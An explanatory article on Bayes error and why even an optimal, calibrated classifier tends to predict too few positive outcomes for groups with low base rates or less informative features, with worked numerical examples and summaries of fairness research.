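# Bayes Error and the Under-Prediction of Positive Outcomes for Minority Groups

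## What Bayes error is

Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach with a given set of features. A classifier is a rule that takes the recorded facts about a case (its features) and returns a label, such as yes or no. Because people with identical features can have different outcomes, neither more training data nor a better algorithm can remove this error while the features stay the same. It is also called irreducible error or noise. The idea comes from statistical decision theory, and it matters wherever classifiers help decide who gets a loan, a job or a place on a course, because the unavoidable mistakes can fall unevenly on different groups of people.

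A training course admits every applicant for one year to learn who passes the final examination. Ten applicants scored in the same band of the entrance test, and the course has no other information about them. Four pass and six fail. A classifier receives the same input for all ten, so it must treat them alike. If it predicts that they fail, it is wrong about four, and if it predicts that they pass, it is wrong about six. Randomising does not help, because a rule that predicts a pass with probability q makes 4 + 2q mistakes on average, which is smallest when q is zero. Four mistakes in ten is therefore the fewest possible with this information, however many earlier years of results the course has.

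### Features, outcomes and the true probability

Here x stands for the features of a case and Y for its outcome, with Y = 1 when the outcome is positive. "Positive" marks the outcome of interest, which in the fairness literature is usually both desirable and the rarer one, such as a pass, a job offer or a high salary. The true probability η(x) (eta) is the share of people with features x whose outcome is positive. In the applicants' test band it is 0.4, if the ten applicants are typical of the band. This share describes the band as a whole. Each applicant either passes or fails, for reasons the test does not capture, and a different set of features would group the same people differently and give different shares.

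η(x) assumes that the population behaves like a fixed probability distribution, so that the share of people with features x is a stable number, and that the prediction does not affect the outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that predictions often change outcomes. They give the case of a university that predicts a student will drop out and then offers help, which may lead the student to stay. The course in the example avoids this problem because it admits everyone and does not act on any prediction.

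A group is a set of people who share a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity, and its base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. Base rates can differ widely between groups. In the Adult data, a set of 48,842 census records long used in fairness research, the positive outcome is a salary above $50,000. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, report a base rate of 30% for the men in these records and 11% for the women. Women make up a third of the records, and women with high salaries make up only 4%.

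### The best rule, one feature value at a time

Among people with the same value of x, a fraction η(x) are positive and 1 − η(x) are negative. Labelling all of them positive gives an error rate of 1 − η(x), and labelling all of them negative gives η(x). The rule with the fewest errors, called the Bayes classifier, therefore labels people positive at every x where η(x) is at least 1/2 and negative everywhere else. At exactly 1/2, both labels give the same error rate.

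It remains to show that the best choice at each x also gives the best rule overall. The error rate of any rule is an average of its error rates at the separate values of x, weighted by how many people have each value. The label that a rule gives at one value places no restriction on the label it gives at another, so making every term as small as possible makes the whole average as small as possible. Duda, Hart and Stork give the argument in this form in *Bayesian decision theory*, a chapter of their textbook *Pattern Classification*, for an observer who has to tell sea bass from salmon by how light each fish looks. The error rate of the Bayes classifier, and so the lowest one possible, is

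Bayes error = average over x of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)),

where min picks the smaller of the two numbers. The same reasoning gives the price of departing from the Bayes classifier. Each person with features x to whom a rule gives the opposite label adds |2η(x) − 1| to the expected number of errors, which is almost nothing where η(x) lies close to 1/2 and almost a whole error where it lies close to 0 or 1.

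Suppose that the course had 1,000 applicants in four test bands:

| Test band | Applicants | Passes | η(x) | Bayes classifier predicts | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lowest) | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | fail | 20 |
| B | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | fail | 60 |
| C | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | fail | 80 |
| D (highest) | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | pass | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 240 | | | 180 |

The Bayes error is 180 in 1,000, or 18%. No rule that uses only the four bands can have a lower error rate. A rule that also predicted a pass in band C would get 80 more passes right and 120 more failures wrong, which adds 40 errors and raises the error rate to 22%. This matches the extra error per person given above, since 200 people at |2 × 0.4 − 1| = 0.2 each come to 40. The Bayes error also depends on who applies. If everyone came from band C, η(x) in that band would still be 0.4, but the Bayes error would be 40%.

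Bayes error comes entirely from class overlap, meaning positive and negative cases with the same feature values. Without overlap, η(x) is 0 or 1 everywhere, so the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x) is always 0 and the Bayes error is zero. At the opposite extreme, the features carry no information about the outcome, and η(x) equals the base rate for everyone. The Bayes classifier then gives everyone the more common label, and its error rate is the share of the rarer class. The fish-sorter is in this position when he has to guess the next fish before he can see it.

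Bayes error can never exceed the share of the rarer class, because always predicting the more common class is wrong only for that share. For the course, this upper limit is 24%. The entrance test is clearly informative, with pass rates ranging from 5% to 80%, but even the best use of it removes only a quarter of the mistakes made by predicting that everyone will fail.

For any number of classes, the Bayes error is one minus the average, over x, of the probability of the most likely class at x. *BOLT* (2025) gives this definition and notes that the Bayes error is hard to compute for data with many features, even when the underlying probabilities are known. In most applications they are unknown, so the Bayes error needs its own estimation methods. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes how people who publish data but do not want others to train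 models on it can alter the data to raise the Bayes error, which lowers the best accuracy any such model could reach. Better measurements can lower the Bayes error, because it depends on the set of features used.

### Scores and labels

Most classifiers assign a label in two steps. The model first computes a score between 0 and 1 that estimates η(x), then gives the positive label to cases whose score is above a decision threshold. The Bayes classifier uses η(x) itself as the score and 1/2 as the threshold. That threshold is right only when a false positive and a false negative are equally bad. When a false positive is much worse, the threshold should be higher, as *Classification* notes.

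A score is calibrated if, among the cases with score s, a share s turn out positive. The true probability is calibrated by definition. A score of 0.24 for every applicant to the course is also calibrated, but it can't distinguish one applicant from another, so a calibrated score isn't necessarily informative. Calibration also doesn't make the score a statement about a single person.

Calibration in a whole population can also hide errors within groups. As *Classification* states, η(x) is calibrated in every group defined by the features, but a score corrected only on average may not be. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026), the classifiers judge one sentence at a time, and about 90% of the sentences used to correct their scores came from news. The overall total came out right, but if manifestos express some value more often than news does, for reasons the classifier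 fails to capture, the average score stays too low for manifestos and too high for news.

In the course example, the scores are exact. Adding up η(x) over the 1,000 applicants gives 20 + 60 + 80 + 80 = 240, exactly the number who pass, but the classifier labels only 100 applicants positive. The false negative rate, the share of actual positives whom the classifier labels negative, is 160 out of 240, or 67%. The false positive rate, the share of actual negatives whom it labels positive, is 20 out of 760, or less than 3%. Lowering the threshold from 1/2 to 0.3 moves band C to the positive side, and the same scores then yield 300 predicted passes, a false negative rate of 33% and a false positive rate of 18%.

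Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, isolated this step from score to label in a model simple enough to analyze without any learning. Half of all cases are positive, and there is a single yes-or-no feature. The Bayes classifier labels half of the cases positive only if the feature's frequency among positives and its frequency among negatives add up to one. Suppose that 50% of the positives and 10% of the negatives have the feature. The true probability of being positive is then 0.83 for people with the feature and 0.36 for people without it, so the Bayes classifier labels positive only the 30% of people who have it, although 50% are positive.

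They then added a group variable to a model of the same kind. Outcome and group were independent, but the feature separated positives from negatives better in one group than in the other. As they varied the base rate from 0 to 1, the predicted labels were independent of group at only three values. The model's probabilities were correct throughout, and the dependence came from the decision rule alone.

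### Measuring under-prediction

Under-prediction can mean that a model gives a group an average score below its base rate, or that it labels fewer members of the group positive than are actually positive. In the course example, the model labels far too few members positive, but its average score is not below the base rate.

For labels, Cunningham and Delany proposed the underestimation score, or US:

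US = the group's predicted positives ÷ its actual positives.

A value below 1 means under-prediction. The US score for the whole course is 100/240, or 0.42. *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning* (2023) instead uses the shortfall as a fraction of the actual positives, which equals one minus the US score, or 0.58 for the course.

The US score takes no account of whether the predictions are correct. A false positive makes up for a false negative in the count, so the score equals 1 whenever the two kinds of mistake are equally numerous, even if both are frequent. In terms of the error rates, with b for the group's base rate,

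US = 1 − false negative rate + false positive rate × (1 − b)/b.

For the course this gives 1 − 0.667 + 0.083, which is 0.42 again. The score falls below 1 exactly when false negatives outnumber false positives, so it needs to be read alongside the classifier's accuracy. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021) also warn in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* that a score of 1 shows only that the classifier predicts the desirable outcome as often as it occurs in the data, not that it treats the group fairly.

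### Where "underestimation" comes from

The data may themselves be unjust, which is a separate problem from underestimation. Kamishima and Akaho (2011), who brought the term "underestimation" into the field, distinguished three causes of unfair predictions in *Fairness-Aware Learning*, a conference paper in Japanese. Prejudice is a dependence of the decision on a sensitive characteristic such as sex, either directly or through other features. Negative legacy is unfairness already present in the training data. Underestimation occurs when decisions are less favourable to a group than the frequencies in the data would warrant.

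Suppose a bank used to refuse minority applicants without assessing them. Its files would then contain few such people. If it also rejected applicants who deserved a loan, its files would contain wrong labels. Both problems are negative legacy, and a model that reproduces the files exactly also reproduces the injustice, with a US score of 1. Underestimation is the additional gap that the algorithm creates between its predictions and its training data. Cunningham and Delany think the data are the source of the problem in most cases. They study the algorithm's contribution because routine measures to prevent overfitting can increase it.

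Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, gave the word a narrower technical meaning: the state of a model that has not fully converged because its training set is finite. Their example, taken from Calders and Verwer, uses the Adult data, in which the share of high earners is 19 percentage points larger among men than among women. In the predictions of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats features as independent within each class, the gap grew to 34 points, or 28 points when the model did not receive sex as a feature. Kamishima and colleagues attributed this mainly to most learning methods' built-in preference for simple patterns, which tends to make them discard rare combinations such as a woman with a high salary. The 2026 work on values in text describes the opposite distortion, a narrowing of the differences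 between groups, but in averages of scores rather than counts of labels.

In 2020, Cunningham and Delany used the term for a classifier that under-predicts an infrequent outcome for a minority group. They attributed the effect to underfitting, which occurs when a model is too simple to capture the finer patterns in its data. A year later, Blanzeisky and Cunningham added Bayes error as a cause. They observe that inputs do not normally determine the outcome, because hidden factors also affect it. In their explanation, when Bayes error is high, at around 25%, a model has to be simple to generalise to new cases, and this simplicity makes it underfit.

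All these accounts attribute underestimation to an imperfect fit. Kamishima and Akaho concluded in 2011 that it would not occur given unlimited data, a learning method that converges to the truth, and no indirect influence of the sensitive characteristic. This is correct for probabilities, and their index of underestimation does compare the data with the probabilities that a model implies. It is not correct for labels in the course example, where a rule that uses the exact value of η(x) predicts 100 passes although 240 people pass. The four bands in that example are invented, however, and the applicants form a single population. The general question is whether a model that fits its data perfectly can still predict too few positives for a group and, if so, what determines the size of the shortfall.

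## How class overlap makes the best classifier under-predict the rarer outcome

Even the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate, makes mistakes where positive and negative cases overlap. When positives are rarer, the classifier usually labels more positives as negative than negatives as positive, so it predicts too few positives overall.

### Counting the two kinds of mistake

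Every actual positive is either a true positive, whom the classifier finds, or a false negative, whom it misses. Everyone whom the classifier labels positive is either a true positive or a false positive. Subtracting the one total from the other removes the true positives and leaves

predicted positives − actual positives = false positives − false negatives.

This identity holds for any classifier because it only counts people. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, derive it for software that marks students' science answers. A false positive there is a weak answer that the software marks high, and a false negative is a strong answer that it marks low. The share of false positives minus the share of false negatives is the net change in the share of high marks. They count both mistakes as shares of all students in a group, whereas the false positive rate and the false negative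 rate divide by the actual negatives and the actual positives. This matters when positives are rare, because even a small false positive rate then applies to a large number of negatives. In the previous section's course example, the classifier missed 160 passes and wrongly predicted 20, so its count of 100 is 140 below the true 240.

*Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes a toy classifier that is only 77% accurate but predicts the correct number of positives, 1,000, because its false positives and false negatives cancel out.

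For the Bayes classifier, the two kinds of mistake add up to the Bayes error. Their difference can never be larger than their sum, so the shortfall, as a share of all people, is at most the Bayes error. With b for the base rate, this means

US ≥ 1 − Bayes error ÷ b.

In the course example, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.18/0.24 = 0.25, and the actual US score is 0.42. The limit depends on the Bayes error relative to the base rate. If half of all people are positive, a Bayes error of 1% allows almost no shortfall. If only 1% are positive, a classifier with the same error can label nobody positive and be right about 99% of people.

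### What the cut at one half discards

Calibrated scores do not themselves under-predict the total number of positives. Among the people who receive score s, a fraction s are positive, so the number of positives among them equals the sum of their scores. This holds for every value of s, so the sum of everyone's scores equals the total number of positives, and the average score equals the base rate.

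Cutting at 1/2 then replaces every score with 0 or 1. A person with a score of 0.4 becomes a 0, which takes 0.4 off the total. A person with a score of 0.8 becomes a 1, which adds 0.2. The shortfall is whatever the cut removes minus whatever it adds:

shortfall = (sum of the scores below 1/2) − (sum of 1 − score over the scores of 1/2 or more).

In the course example, the cut removes 20 + 60 + 80 = 160 expected positives from the three lower bands and adds 100 × 0.2 = 20 to the top band. These are the same 160 false negatives and 20 false positives as before, because a person with a true probability of 0.4 whom the classifier labels negative is a false negative 40% of the time. Similarly, rounding the prices of a hundred 40-pence items to the nearest pound gives a total of zero instead of £40.

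A recent neural text classifier, tested in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* on 14,569 sentences, has a shortfall of this kind. Experts had marked which of 19 human values, if any, each sentence appealed to, and each value appeared in about 3% of sentences on average. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier found 39% fewer value mentions than the experts, which corresponds to a US score of 0.61. Its raw probabilities, however, were too high on average, and before the correction described in the previous section they summed to 14% more than the experts' total.

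This is evidence from 2026 that applying a threshold can by itself produce too few positive labels, even when the scores overestimate the number of positives. It does not measure Bayes error, because a better classifier might have produced more scores near 0 and 1. Part of the overlap may also come from the experts, who agreed only moderately before other experts reviewed their labels.

### Two bell curves

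We can see how the shortfall grows with overlap in an example where η(x) is known and the amount of overlap can vary. Suppose each person has a single feature x, such as a test score. Among negatives, x follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among positives, the curve has the same spread but mean d. The distance d alone determines how informative the feature is. At d = 0 the curves coincide, and when d is large they hardly overlap.

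The share of positives among people with feature value x depends on the heights of the two curves at x, each multiplied by the size of its class. The height of the positives' curve divided by that of the negatives' curve is exp(dx − d²/2). Combining this with the base rate b gives

η(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−dx + d²/2 + L)), where L = ln((1 − b)/b).

Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, gives the same formula for curves with any means and any common spread. The true probability reaches 1/2 where the expression inside exp is zero, so the Bayes classifier labels a person positive if x is at least

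d/2 + L/d.

The midpoint between the two means is d/2. If the classes are equally large, L is zero and the cut lies at that midpoint. If positives are rarer, L is greater than zero and the cut moves towards the positives by L/d. This shift grows as the outcome becomes rarer and as the feature becomes less informative.

If the base rate is 0.30 and the distance d is 1, then L is 0.847 and the cut lies at 0.5 + 0.847 = 1.347. Only 8.9% of negatives fall above the cut, and since negatives make up 70% of people, false positives are 6.2% of everyone. Among positives, 63.6% fall below the cut, so false negatives are 19.1% of everyone. The classifier labels 17.2% of people positive instead of 30%, and the US score is 0.57. The same calculation for four distances gives the following results, with false negatives, false positives and positive labels shown as shares of all people.

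| Distance d | Cut | False negatives | False positives | Labelled positive | US | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.78 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 29.3% | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 8.5% | 5.4% | 26.9% | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 19.1% | 6.2% | 17.2% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 27.8% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 0.13 | 0.30 |

When d falls from 1 to 0.5, the Bayes error rises by only about four percentage points, from 25.3% to 29.6%, while the US score drops from 0.57 to 0.13. Someone monitoring only the error rate could miss that the classifier had almost stopped predicting the positive outcome. Most of the decline in the US score comes from the position of the cut. When d is below about 1.3, the cut lies above the mean of the positives, so a person with the features of a typical positive gets a negative label.

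With two such curves and a base rate below one half, there is always some shortfall. At the cut, η is 1/2, so the two curves have the same height when each is scaled by the size of its class. Missed positives lie below the cut and false positives lie above it. At any distance t from the cut, the scaled curve for missed positives is exp(2Lt/d) times as high as the one for false positives. This factor exceeds 1 when positives are rarer, so missed positives always outnumber false positives. At a base rate of one half, the factor is 1 and the two kinds of mistake are equally common.

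Blanzeisky and Cunningham found that underestimation rises directly with Bayes error, and they attribute this effect to underfitting. In the bell-curve case at d = 1, the Bayes error is about 25%, which they give as an example of a high level. The scores in this case are exact, so there is no underfitting, yet the underestimation score (US) is 0.57. We should therefore expect a correlation between Bayes error and underestimation even from perfect models, though underfitting may add to it in trained ones.

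The count also depends on where people apply the classifier. Tasche considers a fixed rule in a population whose base rate changes, while the feature values of positives and of negatives stay distributed as before. With w for the new base rate,

share labelled positive = w × (true positive rate − false positive rate) + false positive rate,

where the true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate. This is a straight line in w, and it matches the true share at only one value of w. Tasche compares such a classifier to a broken clock, which is also right from time to time. For the rule with d = 1, the matching base rate is about 12%. The Bayes classifier for a population with 30% positives would thus count correctly only in a population with 12%, where it would no longer be the Bayes classifier. Groups within one population can differ in both base rate and distance, so their shortfalls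 can differ too.

### The same calculation with many features

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) extends the calculation from one feature to any number. The paper assumes that the features are independent within each class, and that each feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both classes. The Bayes classifier then adds up the features with fixed weights and compares the total with a cutoff. This total also follows a bell curve in each class, so the problem reduces to one dimension.

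The many features reduce to a single distance, D, known as the Mahalanobis distance. Each feature contributes the difference between its two class means, divided by its standard deviation and then squared. D is the square root of the sum of these squares. With one feature, D is the d of the previous example.

Leino and colleagues label the common class 1 and write p* for its share, which is at least one half. They define bias amplification, B, as the share of people that the classifier assigns to the common class minus the share who belong to it. Their Proposition 1 gives B for the Bayes classifier:

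If a feature is normally distributed with the same variance in both classes, and the class means are D standard deviations apart, the gap between the rate at which the most accurate classifier predicts the positive outcome and its true rate p* is B = 1 − p* − (1 − p*) Φ(β + D/2) − p* Φ(β − D/2), with β = −ln(p*/(1 − p*)) ÷ D and Φ the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When p* is below one half, B is negative, so the classifier predicts the positive outcome less often than it occurs. B approaches zero as D grows and the classes overlap less.

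Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and β moves the cut to allow for unequal class sizes. When the classes are equally large, β is zero. The true share of the rarer class is 1 − p*. Its predicted share is the sum of two groups: people in the rarer class who are labeled correctly, whose share of all people is (1 − p*) Φ(β + D/2), and people in the common class who are given the rarer label by mistake, whose share is p* Φ(β − D/2). B is the true share minus the predicted share. With p* = 0.7 and D = 1, B is 0.128, the gap between the true 30% and the predicted 17.2% in the table above. The US score of the rarer class is 1 − B/(1 − p*).

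Leino and colleagues state as a corollary that B is zero when p* is one half. That result depends on the curves having equal spread. In the yes-or-no example of Kamishima and colleagues, half of all cases were positive, but the Bayes classifier labelled only 30% of cases positive. B cannot exceed 1 − p*, and it reaches that limit when the classifier gives everyone the common label. Leino and colleagues point out that B can come close to this limit with moderately uneven classes. If three quarters of people belong to the common class and D is 1/2, the Bayes classifier assigns nearly 99% of people to it.

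They then trained a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, which makes the same assumptions as the formula, on four public data sets. The table shows their figures and two derived from them: the value of B that Proposition 1 gives for the reported D and p*, and the US score of the rarer class.

| Data set | D | p* | B observed | B from Proposition 1 | US, rarer class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
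| Banknotes | 1.87 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 84.1% |
| Breast cancer | 1.81 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 94.2% |
| Drug consumption | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 75.6% |
| Pima diabetes | 1.15 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 79.9% |

All four classifiers over-predicted the common class, and the two data sets with the smallest distances had by far the largest shortfalls. The results match the formula only approximately. On the breast cancer data, the classifier was right 94% of the time, but two bell curves at the reported distance would allow at most 83%, so the data do not closely follow the assumed model. On the drug data, accuracy was below the 78% achievable by always predicting the common class, so that classifier was not optimal. Leino and colleagues also chose these data sets because they roughly fit the assumption of independent features. The evidence supports the direction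 of the effect better than the exact formula, and the 2026 study of values in text found the same direction with a neural network.

Leino and colleagues call this part of the bias unavoidable, in the sense that removing it lowers accuracy. They distinguish it from a distortion that arises when gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is run on too little data. That distortion disappears as the amount of data grows.

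### A limit for any calibrated classifier

Both of these results assume bell curves. In *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) prove a bound without assuming anything about the shape of the data. They study companies and researchers who infer voters' ethnicity from names and addresses and assign each voter to the most likely group. This rule is the natural extension of the Bayes classifier to more than two classes, and with two classes it is the same as using a probability threshold of 1/2.

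For each class, Dong and colleagues define the bias as the share of people who receive that label minus the average score for that class. Since a calibrated classifier's average scores equal the true shares, the bias of such a classifier is also the gap between the predicted and the true share. They define the mean absolute error of the classifier, or MAE, as the average over people of one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the person's true class. It measures the uncertainty in the scores before anyone turns them into labels. Their Theorem 1 states that for any calibrated classifier and any class,

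bias ≤ MAE.

The bound limits how much a classifier can over-predict a class. With two classes, over-predicting negatives means under-predicting positives by the same amount, so the bound also limits the shortfall in positives.

At one extreme, the features carry no information, and the best classifier gives everyone the label of the largest class. If 30% of people are positive, it labels 100% of people negative when only 70% are, which is the largest distortion possible. The MAE is 0.42, because the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.7 for 70% of people and 0.3 for the other 30%. At the other extreme, the classifier gives probability 1 to everyone's true class, so the MAE is zero, every label is correct, and each class keeps its true share.

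Between the extremes, the MAE is an upper limit on how far a class's predicted share can exceed its true share, and some populations reach it. Dong and colleagues construct one in which the classifier is certain about some people and gives the rest equal probabilities for all K classes. Suppose the people with equal probabilities make up a share c of the population and all ties go to the same class. That class then receives everyone in this group although only 1/K of them belong to it, a gain of c(K − 1)/K. The MAE is also c(K − 1)/K, because the classifier gives the true class of each person in the group a probability of 1/K and makes no error on the others. To show that the gain can never exceed the MAE, they transform any other population into one of this kind step by step, replacing people who have intermediate probabilities with a mixture of people from the two groups that preserves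 the class shares and the MAE. No step reduces the favoured class's gain. Since the gain equals the MAE in the final population, it cannot have exceeded the MAE in the original one.

For two classes, a direct argument also ties the theorem to Bayes error. A person with true probability η contributes 2η(1 − η) to the MAE of the exact scores and min(η, 1 − η) to the Bayes error. The first is at least as large as the second, because it equals the second multiplied by twice the larger of η and 1 − η, and that factor is at least 1. The Bayes error, which already limits the shortfall, is therefore at most the MAE. In the course example, the shortfall is 14%, the Bayes error 18% and the MAE 26%. The Bayes error gives the tighter limit with two classes, but Theorem 1 covers any number of classes and requires only that the scores be calibrated.

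Dong and colleagues also simulated cases between the extremes, using exact probabilities. They drew 100 data sets of 5,000 cases each, with six classes whose shares ranged from 1/2 down to 1/32, and varied how informative the features were. As the features improved, the largest class's gain shrank. When the features were least informative, the smaller classes did not appear among the labels. More accurate scores thus reduce the maximum possible distortion, but Theorem 1 gives no minimum, so a classifier with a high MAE may still produce correct class counts.

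### When the best classifier predicts too many positives

The Bayes classifier usually under-predicts a rare positive outcome, but not always. Suppose that only people who have taken a preparatory course can pass an exam, and that the overall pass rate is 24%. If 40% of people have taken the course and 60% of them pass, η is 0.6 for those who took it and 0 for everyone else. The Bayes classifier then predicts that everyone who took the course passes, which is two thirds more people than actually pass. If instead 60% have taken the course and 40% of them pass, the overall pass rate is still 24%, but η is at most 0.4, so the Bayes classifier predicts that everyone fails.

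The number of predicted positives can also be exactly right. If 24% of people have a true probability of 0.62 and the other 76% have 0.12, then false positives and false negatives are each 9.1% of people. The following table compares these three populations with the four test bands of the earlier example. All have a base rate of 24%.

| True probabilities | Labelled positive | US | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
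| Four test bands, 0.05 to 0.80 | 10% | 0.42 | 18% |
| 0.6 for 40% of people, 0 for the rest | 40% | 1.67 | 16% |
| 0.4 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 0% | 0 | 24% |
| 0.62 for 24% of people, 0.12 for the rest | 24% | 1.00 | 18% |

The test bands and the last population have the same base rate and, to the nearest percentage point, the same Bayes error, but one has a US score of 0.42 and the other has a score of 1, so Bayes error limits the size of the shortfall but does not determine it.

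Whether the Bayes classifier under-predicts depends on how people's true probabilities are spread on either side of 1/2. A person with a true probability of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the expected number of false negatives, and a person with 0.6 adds 0.4 to the expected number of false positives, so the two offset each other, as do any two people whose probabilities are equally far above and below 1/2. The classifier therefore under-predicts whenever there are more people below 1/2 than above it at every distance. In the course example, 300 applicants have a true probability of 0.2 and only 100 have 0.8, while nobody has 0.6 or 0.95 to offset the applicants at 0.4 and 0.05.

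A low base rate makes under-prediction likely, because the true probabilities must average to a small number. Over-prediction requires an unusual distribution, with a cluster of people whose probabilities are just above 1/2 and few positives elsewhere. At least half of the people whom the Bayes classifier labels positive are positive, so it can never predict more than twice the actual number. The US score therefore cannot exceed 2, though under-prediction can lower it to 0.

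Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) wrote in their preprint that the distortion emerges even when the scores are calibrated, and that any imperfect classifier, even the best one, produces it. The published version is more cautious, using "can emerge" and "can induce", which fits the populations above. In their voter records, they also compared the labels with the same model's average scores, which separates the effect of choosing the likeliest group from errors in the scores. New Mexico was an exception, the only state where the largest group received fewer labels than its average score implied.

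## Why the shortfall is larger for some groups

The Bayes classifier's shortfall depends on how a group's true probabilities are spread around 1/2. Groups can differ in their average true probability, which equals the base rate, and in the scatter around that average, which is wider when the features are more informative. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) illustrates both differences with defendants awaiting trial, where the outcome is a new offence. One group can therefore have a larger shortfall than another because a smaller share of its members is positive, or because the features separate its positives from its negatives less well.

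### Different base rates

In the Adult data, 30% of men and 11% of women are positive. Suppose a single feature x follows the same two bell curves for men and women, with d = 1.5, so that it is equally informative about both. The Bayes classifier, which here uses each person's sex, labels a man positive if x is at least 0.75 + 0.847/1.5 = 1.31, and a woman if x is at least 0.75 + 2.091/1.5 = 2.14. The threshold is higher for women because a smaller share of them are positive.

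| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 43% | 74% |
| False positive rate | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| False negatives, share of the group | 12.8% | 8.1% |
| False positives, share of the group | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| Labelled positive | 23.8% | 4.3% |
| US | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Bayes error | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The women have half the Bayes error of the men and a much lower US. The classifier is more accurate for women (90%) than for men (81%), but it identifies only 26 of every 100 high-earning women, compared with 57 of every 100 high-earning men. Someone who audited only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the classifier serves women better.

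The error rate and the US score disagree because the error rate divides mistakes by all members of the group, while the US score divides predicted positives by actual positives. The shortfall is almost the same share of all members in both groups, at 6.2 percentage points for men and 6.7 for women. But 30% of the men are actual positives, compared with 11% of the women, so the women's shortfall is a much larger share of their positives. The women's Bayes error is also higher per actual positive, at 0.87 mistakes compared with 0.65 for men.

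Only a much better feature could make up for the low base rate. For the women to reach the men's US of 0.79, their curves would have to be about 2.4 apart instead of 1.5. Their Bayes error would then be below 6%, less than a third of the men's.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* also describes a real case in which differing base rates explain most of the gap in false positive rates. In Broward County, Florida, police re-arrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The features were about equally informative for both groups, with an AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative) of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. But at a threshold of 25%, the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. Because the positive outcome is undesirable here, the difference harms the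 group with the higher base rate. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of offending.

### When the model does not know the group

The US of 0.39 for women is for a classifier that knows each person's sex. A group-blind model must use one cutoff for everyone. Men make up two thirds of the Adult records, so the base rate in the whole population is 23.7%, and the best single cutoff is 1.53. The false negative rate is then 51% and the false positive rate 6.3% for both men and women. The US falls to 0.63 for men and rises to 1.00 for women, so the model now under-predicts positive outcomes for men but not for women.

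This happens because the model cannot tell a woman from a man with the same x, so it gives both the same score. The women's scores therefore average above their base rate, which offsets the positives lost to the cut at 1/2. The offset is almost exact only by coincidence in these numbers. Although the US is 1.00, the model misses half of the women who are high earners, and about half of the women it labels positive are not high earners. The error rate also rises for both groups, from 9.6% to 11.2% among women and from 19.4% to 19.8% among men.

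Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call this situation label shift, where base rates differ between groups but the features of positives have the same distribution in every group, as do the features of negatives. They show that any group-blind model then has equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates across groups, regardless of its accuracy, while an optimal model with access to the group generally does not. They use the term presentation shift for the opposite case, in which base rates are equal but the features of positives or negatives differ by group. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of the settings they examine.

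Equal error rates also compress the difference between groups. If both groups share the same true and false positive rates, the gap between their shares of positive labels equals the gap between their base rates multiplied by (true positive rate − false positive rate). In the example, a true gap of 19 points becomes a predicted gap of 8. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) turns this into a lower limit on error, which holds for every distribution. With p for the base rate of the whole population,

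error rate ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − predicted gap ÷ true gap).

The limit for the group-blind rule is 13.6%, and its actual error rate is 16.9%. A rule with equal error rates can have a low error only if its labels reproduce most of the true gap.

Leaving out group membership changes nothing when people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome, whatever their group. Pfohl and colleagues call this covariate shift. It would apply to the earlier training course example if the 1,000 applicants belonged to two groups with the same pass rate in each test band.

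| | Applicants in bands A, B, C, D | Passes | Base rate | Predicted passes | US | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 240, 200, 170, 90 | 192 | 27% | 90 | 0.47 | 20% |
| Group 2 | 160, 100, 30, 10 | 48 | 16% | 10 | 0.21 | 14% |

The classifier predicts a pass in band D and a fail everywhere else, whether or not it is given the applicant's group. It makes fewer mistakes per applicant on Group 2 than on Group 1, but Group 2's US score is less than half as high, because most of its passes come from bands where failing is more common.

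### Features that separate one group better

Now suppose two groups have the same base rate, 30%, but the curves are 1.5 apart in the first group and 1 apart in the second. The first group has a US score of 0.79 and a Bayes error of 0.19, while the second has a US score of 0.57 and a Bayes error of 0.25. This time the group with more errors is also the more under-predicted. Its features are less informative, so its members' true probabilities are closer to 0.30 and fewer of them exceed 1/2, the threshold for a positive label.

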